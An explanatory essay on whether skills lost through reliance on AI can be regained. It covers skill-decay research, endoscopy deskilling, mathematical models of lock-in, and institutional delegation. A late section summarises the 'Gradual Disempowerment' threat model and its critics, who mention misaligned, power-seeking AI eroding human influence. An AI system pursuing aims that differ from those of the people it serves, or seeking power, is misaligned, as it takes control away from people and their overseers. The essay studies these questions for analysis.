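People who let a skill lapse can usually regain it with practice, often faster than they first learned it. Someone who never learned the skill doesn't have this advantage, and an organisation that has lost everyone who could teach it may have to work it out again. Reliance on AI could lead to any of these situations. Most of the evidence on recovery predates today's AI, and almost nobody has taken AI away from people who rely on it and measured how their skills recover.

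### How much do experts forget?

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), the psychologist Winfred Arthur and three co-authors combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. Within a day of training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, their average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training, so the average person would have performed worse than about 92 per cent of a newly trained group. People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones.

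Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually handled by automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

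*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found more erosion in hand flying itself. In the study, 126 pilots flew a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than the time since a pilot's initial training. But airlines don't assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Neither study tested how fast out-of-practice pilots improved with more practice.

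### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. From then on, the software was on for some days and off for others.

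The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The confidence interval for this six-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The doctors' workload is a bigger problem. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors in a hurry may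 miss more, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, stresses this gap and adds that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres had previously had a few unusually good months.

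When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was lower than their rate before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. If it helped these doctors too, something must have lowered their detection rate both with and without it. The cause could have been a loss of skill, busier clinics or healthier patients. Data from similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

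Other studies have not found the same fall. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes three years of data on 53 endoscopists. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomised either. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it, and asked for proper trials.

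Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They may have become used to waiting for the software's markers and looked less actively on days without them, a habit that could disappear soon after the software is removed. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be moving their attention to parts of the task the software doesn't do. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, for example by having doctors regularly work with it switched off.

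### How fast is relearning?

Psychologists have measured relearning since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long he took to relearn them. After a day, relearning took about a third less time than the original learning, and after a month about a fifth less.

Physical skills can come back much faster. Fleishman and Parker (1962), in *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill*, trained people on a task that resembled steering an aircraft towards a target on radar. After breaks of up to two years, they had lost little of the skill, and they regained it within minutes of starting to practise again.

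The work that people hand over to AI is mostly cognitive, so it may be harder to relearn than steering, though it is also more meaningful than nonsense syllables. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies imply half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills. With a half-life of three months, someone who stopped practising for a year would keep only a sixteenth of what practice had added. But a poor first attempt after a long break is little guide to how quickly the next attempts will improve. The speed of relearning could matter more than the speed of forgetting. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), relearning speed sets the point at which a population that relies on AI returns to working without it.

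### Novices who never learn

A novice who uses AI from the start has no old skill to recover. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Students who used a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also analyses millions of records from a commercial learning platform, and finds that AI has reduced both the time students spend on maths problems and how much they learn from them.

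*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in adults. In the largest experiment, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for the rest. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. In an earlier fractions experiment, the gap was 17 percentage points, but the rules for excluding participants had probably removed more of the weaker ones from the group without AI.

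The participants had used AI for at most about 15 minutes. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, so the result probably reflects missed practice and lower motivation rather than lost skill. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and in two of the three experiments the AI users skipped significantly more problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use it.

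Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, followed 124 people who had to put six objects in order using logical clues. During the middle part of the experiment, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. From the first part to the last, people without this help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute. Those who had to give up a larger fraction for each hint improved by 1.66, and those who had to give up a smaller fraction improved by 1.32. All three groups improved, though access to the AI may have slowed learning.

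Even this is weak evidence, because a gap as large as the one between the first and last groups would arise by chance about one time in ten if AI made no difference. The groups were equally accurate by the end, although those who had been offered cheap help took longer. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more, but they may have differed in other ways too.

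A three-month study of chess clubs suggests that the timing of help also matters over longer periods. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30 per cent, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64 per cent. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the harm came from asking for help with problems that were hard but within the student's reach.

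Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found the opposite effect in writing. They taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing. Some participants practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, some practised alone and some did not practise. In a later test without AI, those who had used the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had put in less effort. The advantage was just as large the next day. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter that the AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with the tool.

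This last result suggests why the studies disagree. An improved letter is an example the reader can imitate, whereas the answer to one fraction problem helps little with the next. The test also somewhat favoured the tool, because raters scored the letters on the same five principles. But other judges, who did not know how anyone had practised, also slightly preferred the people who had used AI when choosing which applicants to interview. There is much less evidence from medical training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results later on, but it covered only six doctors.

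Someone's failure to learn a skill can go unnoticed while AI is available. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing in what they have learned. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, and found patterns suggesting that contests that ban AI screen out people who use it instead of practising, but not those who use it alongside practice. Many occupations have no such test after initial training. If the missing skill is noticed only when the AI fails, the person has to learn it from the beginning, possibly long after their training ended.

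### When nobody is left to teach

Learning a skill from the beginning also requires someone to learn from. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories to study this problem in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so they pass it on mainly by working together. For example, a recipe does not fully replace a cook's feel for when dough is ready.

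Nuclear weapons designers had detailed records and powerful computer simulations, but knowing when to trust a simulation took judgement, which they had developed through years of work on real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, and the last experienced designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent some of what the designers had known.

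Some of their evidence comes from countries that copied the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the original. Yet the Soviet Union needed four years after the war to test a bomb, and Britain needed more than five from its decision to build one. The American wartime project had taken about three. Lack of tacit knowledge was probably not the only reason they took longer, because both countries had to build the industry that produces plutonium, and they had fewer resources than the United States.

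A more direct example is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. A plant in Tennessee had stopped making the material by the end of the 1980s, but the government needed more when it prepared to refurbish the warheads around 2000. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

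Engineers rebuilt the process from the records that remained, but the material had defects. According to an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they discovered that an impurity in one ingredient had been essential. Modern purification removed it, and the original workers had never known it mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone. Production succeeded in 2008, about eight years after the agency identified the problem, and the agency had spent $69 million fixing the production difficulties.

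The loss of Fogbank was therefore reversible, but renewed demand alone did not restore production. In terms of Dixit's model of entry and exit, the lost knowledge had raised the cost of re-entering the market. The government was willing to pay that cost for a nuclear warhead, but a company might well decide that an ordinary product wasn't worth it. Fogbank may also be an unusually bad case, because factories that restart old processes without trouble attract little attention.

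Organisations can also lose know-how while they are still producing. Benkard (2000) estimated in *Learning and Forgetting* that Lockheed lost almost 40 per cent of its accumulated production experience each year while it was building the L-1011 airliner. Staff turnover is one likely reason.

AI could contribute to such losses if it reduces the contact between experienced staff and beginners. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, describes this risk in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM. Senior programmers can work faster with AI, but their junior colleagues have fewer chances to learn by working with them. So far, nobody has documented an organisation that lost an essential skill this way. Such a loss would take time to appear, because the people who can teach the skill now may not retire for decades.

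### The missing experiment

To test for hysteresis, researchers would have to introduce AI, remove it and track people's unaided skill for long enough to see whether it returns. None of the AI studies described here did this. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and Lira and colleagues within a day. The Polish centres never stopped using AI, so their results without it come from days between those when they used it. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, tested students 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it still remembered less. But a single test cannot show whether a gap is closing, and the students had no particular reason to relearn the material.

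A better study could take hospitals that have used detection software for several years and switch it off for a year in a random half of them. If the doctors' unaided detection recovered within weeks, they had probably lost little more than a habit. Recovery might also be slow, taking most of the year. If detection levelled off below the rate of similar doctors who had never used AI, that would suggest a lasting loss.

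Such a study would have to be large. Researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period they compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 22.4 and 28.4 per cent. The four Polish centres performed 795 in the three months before they introduced AI, so measuring recovery month by month would take at least a dozen centres of that size, and more if doctors differed greatly.

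Switching off software that helps patients would also be hard to justify, but some hospitals stop using it for their own reasons. Zhou's hospital stopped after a three-month trial in which the software had not raised detection. Researchers could follow doctors after such a decision and measure how well their skills recover, without depriving patients of a tool the hospital would otherwise have kept. A hospital that had used the software for years would be preferable.

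## Could skill loss trap a population in reliance on AI?

Skill loss could in theory trap a population in reliance on AI. In several mathematical models, people who have lost skill by relying on AI keep relying on it, even though they would earn more with the skill they used to have. But nobody has fitted the two most detailed models to real data, and the trap in those models depends on people judging by present earnings without looking far ahead.

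### When does skill loss outweigh crowding?

Imagine a large group of freelance copywriters who each choose between writing advertisements unaided and writing them with AI. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, a person who works unaided earns an amount equal to their skill, which runs from 0 for a complete novice to 1 for an expert. A person who uses AI earns

b − cx

where b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people who use it and c is the strength of crowding. Crowding means that AI-assisted work loses value when many people use similar tools, because their work looks alike. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help improved people's short stories but made the stories more similar to each other.

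Skill rises towards 1 in copywriters who work unaided and falls towards 0 in those who use AI. From time to time, each copywriter compares earnings with a randomly chosen colleague, and is more likely to copy that colleague's way of working if the colleague earns more.

Once skills have settled, average skill is 1 − x. If 30 per cent of copywriters use AI, for example, average skill is 0.7. Suppose for now that everyone has the average skill. AI's advantage over unaided work is then

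(b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

Each additional AI user lowers average skill, which reduces earnings from unaided work, and adds to crowding, which reduces earnings from AI. As AI spreads, it becomes more attractive relative to unaided work if c is less than 1, because the loss of skill has the larger effect, and less attractive if c is greater than 1, because crowding does.

With b = 0.6 and c = 0.25, skill loss outweighs crowding, and there is an unstable equilibrium where 53 per cent of copywriters use AI. If 40 per cent use it, unaided work pays 0.6 and AI pays 0.5, so AI use declines. If 70 per cent use it, unaided work pays 0.3 and AI pays 0.425, so AI use grows. In general, universal use and no use are both stable if b lies between c and 1. With b = 1.1 and c = 1.2, by contrast, the group settles with half its members using AI, wherever it starts.

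Frigerio and colleagues also let people switch at random now and then, at a rate m. The equilibria then satisfy

b = 1 − (1 − c)x + m(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x))

For two stable states to exist, this curve has to slope downwards somewhere. The last term always slopes upwards, by at least 8m, so the condition is

1 − c > 8m

With c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016, so the condition holds easily. If b starts low and rises slowly, no more than about 5 per cent of people use AI until b reaches the fold at 0.925. Adoption then jumps to more than 99 per cent. If b then falls, adoption stays above about 95 per cent until b reaches the other fold, at 0.325. This is hysteresis in the strict sense, with the benefit of AI as the driver.

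The outcome also depends on how crowding grows as more people use AI. If crowding is weak at first and becomes severe only when most people use AI, the jump can end at partial adoption, and two stable states can exist even when c is 1 or more.

### Why does the loop shrink when skills belong to individuals?

A model that gives everyone the average skill exaggerates the trap, because people who work without AI have been practising and are usually better than average. An AI user considering a return to unaided work sees what these people earn.

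How much better they are depends on a ratio, r, which is the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people switch between the two ways of working. If r is small, people switch back and forth before their skills have time to change, so everyone stays close to the average. If r is large, people stick with one way of working for long enough to become experts or to forget most of what they knew. The average skill of those who currently work unaided is approximately

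1 − x/(1 + r)

With r = 1 and 70 per cent of people using AI, this is 0.65, although the average for the whole population is still 0.3. In the earlier example, using AI had a payoff of 0.425 at this level of use, which was enough to attract more users. Using AI now has a lower payoff than working unaided, so AI use falls.

The condition for two stable states becomes

1/(1 + r) − c > 8m

At r = 1, the folds move from b = 0.325 and 0.925 to about 0.79 and 0.96, so the range of b with two stable states shrinks by more than two thirds. Simulations of 4,000 people closely matched this prediction. When r exceeds about 2.8, the loop disappears.

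A large r makes a collective trap less likely, but the same persistence also divides the population. Frigerio and colleagues simulated three populations in which about 40 per cent of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6. With r = 0.03, nearly everyone's skill was close to the average, whereas with r close to 3, most people were either near-experts or had almost no skill left. A survey that reported only average skill would miss this division.

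### More varied AI output makes return harder

If AI tools produced more varied work, there would be less crowding to limit AI use in this model. Frigerio and colleagues show that c is proportional to how concentrated AI output is on a few types of work, compared with human output. In their example with r = 1, making the output varied enough to reduce c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the return fold from 0.79 to 0.65, so AI would have to become considerably worse before people gave it up.

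The adoption fold moves only from 0.96 to 0.95. When few people use AI, there is almost no crowding to reduce, whereas near full adoption, less crowding benefits nearly everyone. Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI output should be monotonous, since variety may be valuable for other reasons.

### What does it take to return?

Lambiotte independently developed a very similar model and used it to find out what would let a population return to unaided work. He first left out crowding and random switching, so using AI always yields b.

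In a population of experts with one AI user, each expert earns 1 and the AI user earns b, so AI use spreads only if b is greater than 1. Skill erosion doesn't affect this threshold, because none of the experts has lost any skill yet.

Suppose one person stops using AI in a population that has forgotten how to work without it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout starts with no skill and relearns it at a rate λ, so after a time t their skill is 1 − e^(−λt). Colleagues may copy the holdout, but the holdout may also go back to AI. Unaided work spreads only if each holdout persuades more than one other person before going back, which happens if the holdout's average skill while holding out is greater than b.

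If earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, holdouts give up at a nearly constant rate, k. The share of holdouts still working unaided after time t is then e^(−kt). Averaging their skill over the time they hold out gives

λ/(λ + k) = r/(1 + r)

because r is λ divided by k. The population returns to unaided work only if b falls below this value.

If people need about five weeks to relearn most of a skill (λ = 0.2 per week) and holdouts last two weeks on average (k = 0.5 per week), then r is 0.4 and the return threshold is 0.29. In that case, a population that already relies on AI can stay reliant when the payoff from AI is between 0.29 and 1, although a population of experts would not have adopted it at that payoff. The return threshold is 0.09 if r is 0.1, 0.5 if r is 1 and 0.8 if r is 4. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1 and there would be no hysteresis.

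When earnings have a stronger influence, the least skilled holdouts switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of the rest. For r = 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.32 with the strength of imitation Lambiotte uses. To check this, he placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users with no skill, and the holdouts stopped winning people over at some value of b between 0.30 and 0.34.

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill but not on how fast they lose it, because the holdout has already lost all of it. In the simulations, making erosion four times as fast did not change the threshold, while doubling the speed of relearning raised it from 0.32 to 0.49. But faster erosion makes it easier for a population to tip into reliance. With b = 0.6, a population whose skills have settled tips once AI use passes 71 per cent if erosion is half as fast as relearning, and 48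 per cent if erosion is twice as fast.

The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70 per cent of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. They returned to unaided work if the skill was mostly among people who didn't use AI, and ended up relying on AI completely if it was mostly among people who did. An unaided worker's skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome as an AI user's, because AI users lose much of their skill before they return to unaided work.

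Adding crowding raises the return threshold to c + r/(1 + r). Two stable states then exist only if c is less than 1/(1 + r). Frigerio and colleagues found the same condition for the case without random switching.

### A temporary advantage with a lasting effect

Companies often introduce a product at a low price and raise the price later. Lambiotte tested how such an offer could affect a population of 10,000 people, most of whom worked unaided. He raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, then returned it to 0.6. People switched at random more often in this test than in the earlier calculations, which narrowed the range of b with two stable states to between 0.48 and 0.82.

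After a boost of 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI. After 16 units, six did, and after 17, all of them did. A time unit is the average time before a person reconsiders how to work. If that is a week, the boost must last about four months for populations to stay with AI.

In the populations that stayed with AI, most people were earning 0.6, down from nearly 1 before the boost. They were still using AI 400 time units later, about 80 times as long as skills take to adjust, and 0.6 is within the range that has two stable states. This is therefore hysteresis rather than a slow recovery, although chance could eventually tip a finite population back.

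The critical duration depends on how fast people lose skill. It was 37 units when they lost it a quarter as fast, and 11 when they lost it four times as fast. It was also longer, about 24 units, when people switched at random less often, because fewer people were using AI when the boost began.

### Do other models agree?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They model a population's skill, H, and the share of work it delegates to AI, D:

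dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning through practice, at a rate α, and the second is forgetting, at a rate β. Learning is very slow when there is little skill to build on. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, and when others delegate. In this model, a population that has lost all its skill keeps delegating no matter how bad the AI is.

The models disagree about this mainly because Park and colleagues' equations track only the population's average skill, so no individual can relearn first and set an example. Their model is the extreme case of Lambiotte's, in which r is close to zero and the return threshold nearly disappears.

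Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible because recovery from zero starts at a rate of only 0.01α. But learning speeds up as skill returns. Under the model's equation, if everyone stopped using AI, skill would rise from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α units of time, not the 100/α implied by the starting rate. In this model, a population stays dependent mainly because its members keep choosing AI, and much less because they couldn't relearn.

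They also report a critical level of AI capability, at about 85 per cent of a human expert's. In simulations of 100 people, skill settled above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but at only 0.16 when AI capability was 0.90. In the equations, the skilled state remains stable until AI matches a full expert, but in the simulations chance pushes people out of that state earlier, so the threshold is not a fold. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI almost doubled skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, but this was still less than a third of full skill.

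Unlike the other modellers, Park and colleagues compare their equations with data. They fit the forgetting rate to four cases of skill loss, including the Polish endoscopy study, but they use only one measurement per case, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They also fit school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access to represent delegation. They acknowledge that this evidence supports the rates of decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

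A different kind of trap appears in Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. He models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, z, which people maintain by exploring, for example by diagnosing faults and trying alternatives. In his main example,

dz/dt = 4ez²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

where e is the amount of exploring people do. AI that supplies ready answers reduces e. Because z is squared, ability is much easier to rebuild when plenty of it is left, as it might be in a firm that still has mentors and working routines.

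With no AI, e is 0.85 and there are two stable states, z = 0.95 and z = 0, separated by a threshold at about 0.05. Once AI reduces e below 0.5, the upper state disappears and z falls towards zero. If the firm gives up AI while z is still above the threshold, it recovers. If z is already below it, the firm's ability keeps declining even without AI, and only outside help such as retraining can restore it. In this example, the firm has to lose about 95 per cent of its ability before it is trapped.

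The trap also depends on the assumption that rebuilding skills has increasing returns. Without that assumption, skills in Battu's model recover smoothly. The assumption is plausible for an organisation that has lost its last experienced staff, as with Fogbank, but less plausible for individuals, who usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

| Model | What creates the second stable state | What happens if AI disappears |
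|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | Skill loss outweighs crowding | People relearn |
| Lambiotte | Holdouts give up before they have relearned enough | People relearn |
| Park and colleagues | People compare AI with an average skill that has collapsed | People relearn, slowly at first |
| Battu | Rebuilding is harder when less ability remains | Ability recovers only if enough is left |

According to Frigerio and colleagues, David Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) finds tipping points and hysteresis in a single user's competence and reliance on a tool. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), by Ricard Solé and colleagues, treats dependence on AI like an epidemic and also finds tipping points and lock-in. *The Augmentation Trap* (2026), by Michael Caosun and Sinan Aral, shows how differences in skill can emerge between workers who each decide how much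 to delegate. Battu cites work by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on "knowledge collapse", which concerns a society's shared knowledge rather than individual skill. These models do not confirm one another, because several of them assume that unused skill decays.

### How strong is the trap?

In Lambiotte's model without crowding, nobody's earnings depend on what other people do, so anyone could stop using AI on their own and eventually earn 1 instead of 0.6. People keep using it because they compare present earnings and don't consider what they could earn after relearning. An AI user who copies a skilled colleague earns very little at first and may soon go back to AI.

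Someone who looks further ahead might persist. If relearning follows the five-week timescale used above, a person with no skill would earn less than 0.6 for about four and a half weeks and would have made up the loss after about eleven. Many people would accept that if they knew it in advance. The trap is much stronger for skills that take years to relearn, because the loss grows in proportion to the relearning time. An employee with deadlines may also be unable to work badly for a month, even if it would be worthwhile later. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about technology applies here too, because an employer who expects to gain from a skilled workforce has a reason to pay for the relearning.

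Both main models also hold the quality of AI fixed unless the modeller changes it. If AI improves until it pays more than expert work even when everyone uses it (b greater than 1 + c), and it stays that good, almost everyone adopts it whether or not skills erode, and they earn more than experts did. The return threshold then matters only if AI later becomes worse or more expensive, or if people want to stop using it for reasons other than earnings, such as enjoying expert work or wanting to be able to cope without AI.

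The trap matters when AI has become worse than expert work but is still better than what its users can now do unaided. If AI became completely unavailable, b would be zero, which is below the return threshold in both main models. People would have a difficult period while they relearned, but this would be a slow recovery, not hysteresis.

Tools that teach their users would weaken the feedback. Lambiotte considers AI that works better for skilled users. In an example with crowding and random switching, the range of b with two stable states shrinks in width from 0.24 to 0.14 and then 0.05 as the AI's output depends more on the user's skill. In Battu's model, AI that encourages exploration makes ability grow instead of shrink. Lira and colleagues tested a writing tool that left its users better at writing without it, which suggests that tools that teach are possible.

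The two main models seem to disagree about tools that preserve some skill because they make different assumptions about how far skill can fall. Lambiotte finds that slowing erosion leaves the return threshold unchanged, while Frigerio and colleagues find that preserving enough skill eliminates the second stable state. In Lambiotte's model, even slow erosion eventually leaves users with no skill, whereas Frigerio and colleagues allow for a level, f, below which skill never falls. Without crowding, the return threshold is then (f + r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.4, a tool that kept its users at half of full skill would raise the threshold from 0.29 to 0.64. A tool that only delayed the loss would give people more time to change course, but would not make it easier to return later.

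People may also use the time AI saves to learn something else. When Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model, total skill rose slightly, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other.

### Which data would settle the key ratios?

The most important number is r, and researchers could estimate it from two measurements. Frigerio and colleagues give the formula

r = 0.69 × T/h

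Here h is the time an unused skill takes to fall by half. T measures how persistent people's choices are, and is roughly how long someone's current use of AI helps predict their later use. If h is three months and T is one month, r is 0.23 and the loop is wide. If T is a year, r is about 2.8, which is where the loop disappears in the paper's example. Researchers could estimate h from repeated tests of unaided skill, and T from records of AI use over time.

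To estimate the return threshold, researchers would have to measure relearning separately from skill loss, because people may relearn a skill much faster than they lost it. The most useful data would come from people who stop using AI. Researchers could measure how quickly their unaided performance recovers and how long they persist before they go back to using AI.

A single survey could provide a partial check. If the lowest possible skill is zero and the population has settled, Frigerio and colleagues' model implies that

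skill gap = variance of skill/(x(1 − x))

where the gap is the difference in average unaided skill between people who currently work without AI and people who use it. If half of a profession uses AI and the variance is 0.125, the gap should be 0.5. However, a gap could also arise because less skilled people are more likely to choose AI in the first place, so a survey cannot replace following the same people over time.

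Researchers would also need values for b and c, which probably differ between tasks. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI scored higher than people on structured tasks but lower on open-ended ones. Researchers could estimate c by tracking how the price of AI-assisted work changes as more competitors use similar tools.

Battu proposes an experiment that would directly test for dependence on the past. Researchers would bring randomly chosen teams to the same final level of AI use by different routes, for example by giving some teams much more AI for a year and then reducing it. They would then test every team on unfamiliar problems without AI. A difference between the teams could still reflect slow recovery, so the researchers would have to keep testing them and retrain a random half of those that had used more AI. If the retrained teams kept their ability after the training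 ended, while the others showed no sign of catching up, a second stable state would be a much better explanation than slow relearning.

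## Can institutions take back decisions they have delegated?

Institutions often take back work they have delegated, sometimes within days, but they may need years to do it well again. Delegation here means handing a task or decision to an AI system or an outside body while keeping at least a formal right to take it back. Most of the evidence comes from outsourcing and from fairly simple automated systems, because few institutions have relied on modern AI for long.

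Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The argument consists of six claims:

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will | A starting condition |
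| They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thinking | A cause |
| If AI replaces that work, people lose influence | A one-way effect |
| Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | A one-way effect |
| Losing influence in one sphere speeds its loss in others | Reinforcing feedback |
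| Together, these losses leave people permanently unable to command resources or shape outcomes | Irreversibility |

A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed. A government that depends on oil revenue has less reason to, and the same might be true of one that depended on taxes from automated companies. Similarly, a ruler who depends on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd.

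When AI replaces workers and they lose influence, this forms a loop only if the loss of influence leads to more replacement. For example, companies that profit from AI could use their money to obtain laws that favour further automation. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which people and employers invest less in human skills as AI improves, which makes people even less able to compete with it.

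As with the free buses, such feedback may be too weak to keep the losses growing. Suppose people lose half a point of influence over politics for each point they lose over the economy, and vice versa. After an initial loss of 10 points over the economy, their losses would level off at 13.3 points there and 6.7 over politics. The losses would keep growing only if the product of the two effects, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, were at least 1. Nobody has measured either effect, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open where any thresholds lie.

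*Position* (2025), the conference version of the paper, calls the final loss "effectively irreversible". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so evidence of the loss alone would not be enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to connect the loss of influence to the inability to restore it. It argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as a costly delay and delegate more, so people's abilities decline until they can no longer contest what the AI does. The final step assumes that nobody can rebuild those abilities, but the evidence on relearning gives little reason to assume that about individuals.

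People might lose influence even if they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is mainly about individuals' use of AI, suggests that workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are cheaper, even though their output reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want.

Some critics doubt that this could happen if AI systems did what their users wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is largely sympathetic, objects that the paths described in *Gradual Disempowerment* still rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Its author worries more about power-seeking. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise disputes that this problem would remain if the technical ones were solved. An AI adviser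 that faithfully served its user could warn that the user was losing control. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors replied to another critic that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if none of the assumptions the critic had listed fully held.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Matthew Barnett, answering a forum post by Kulveit (2025), questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad, since the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. His objection doesn't bear on whether anyone could reverse such a loss.

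### What would make a delegated decision hard to take back?

Suppose a city council lets an AI system decide applications for housing support. After five years, most of the officers who used to decide them have retired or found other work. The council could measure its remaining ability to decide cases itself by counting the people who have decided one unaided in the past year. If it has 6 such people but would need 40, and each new one takes two years to train, it cannot take the decisions back quickly, even if its contract allows it to.

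The council's records and procedures will probably have changed too. Officers used to write a page of notes about each family, but the system needs only 30 coded answers, so nobody collects the rest. If this has happened, an experienced officer should be able to decide a smaller share of recent applications from the file alone than of older ones.

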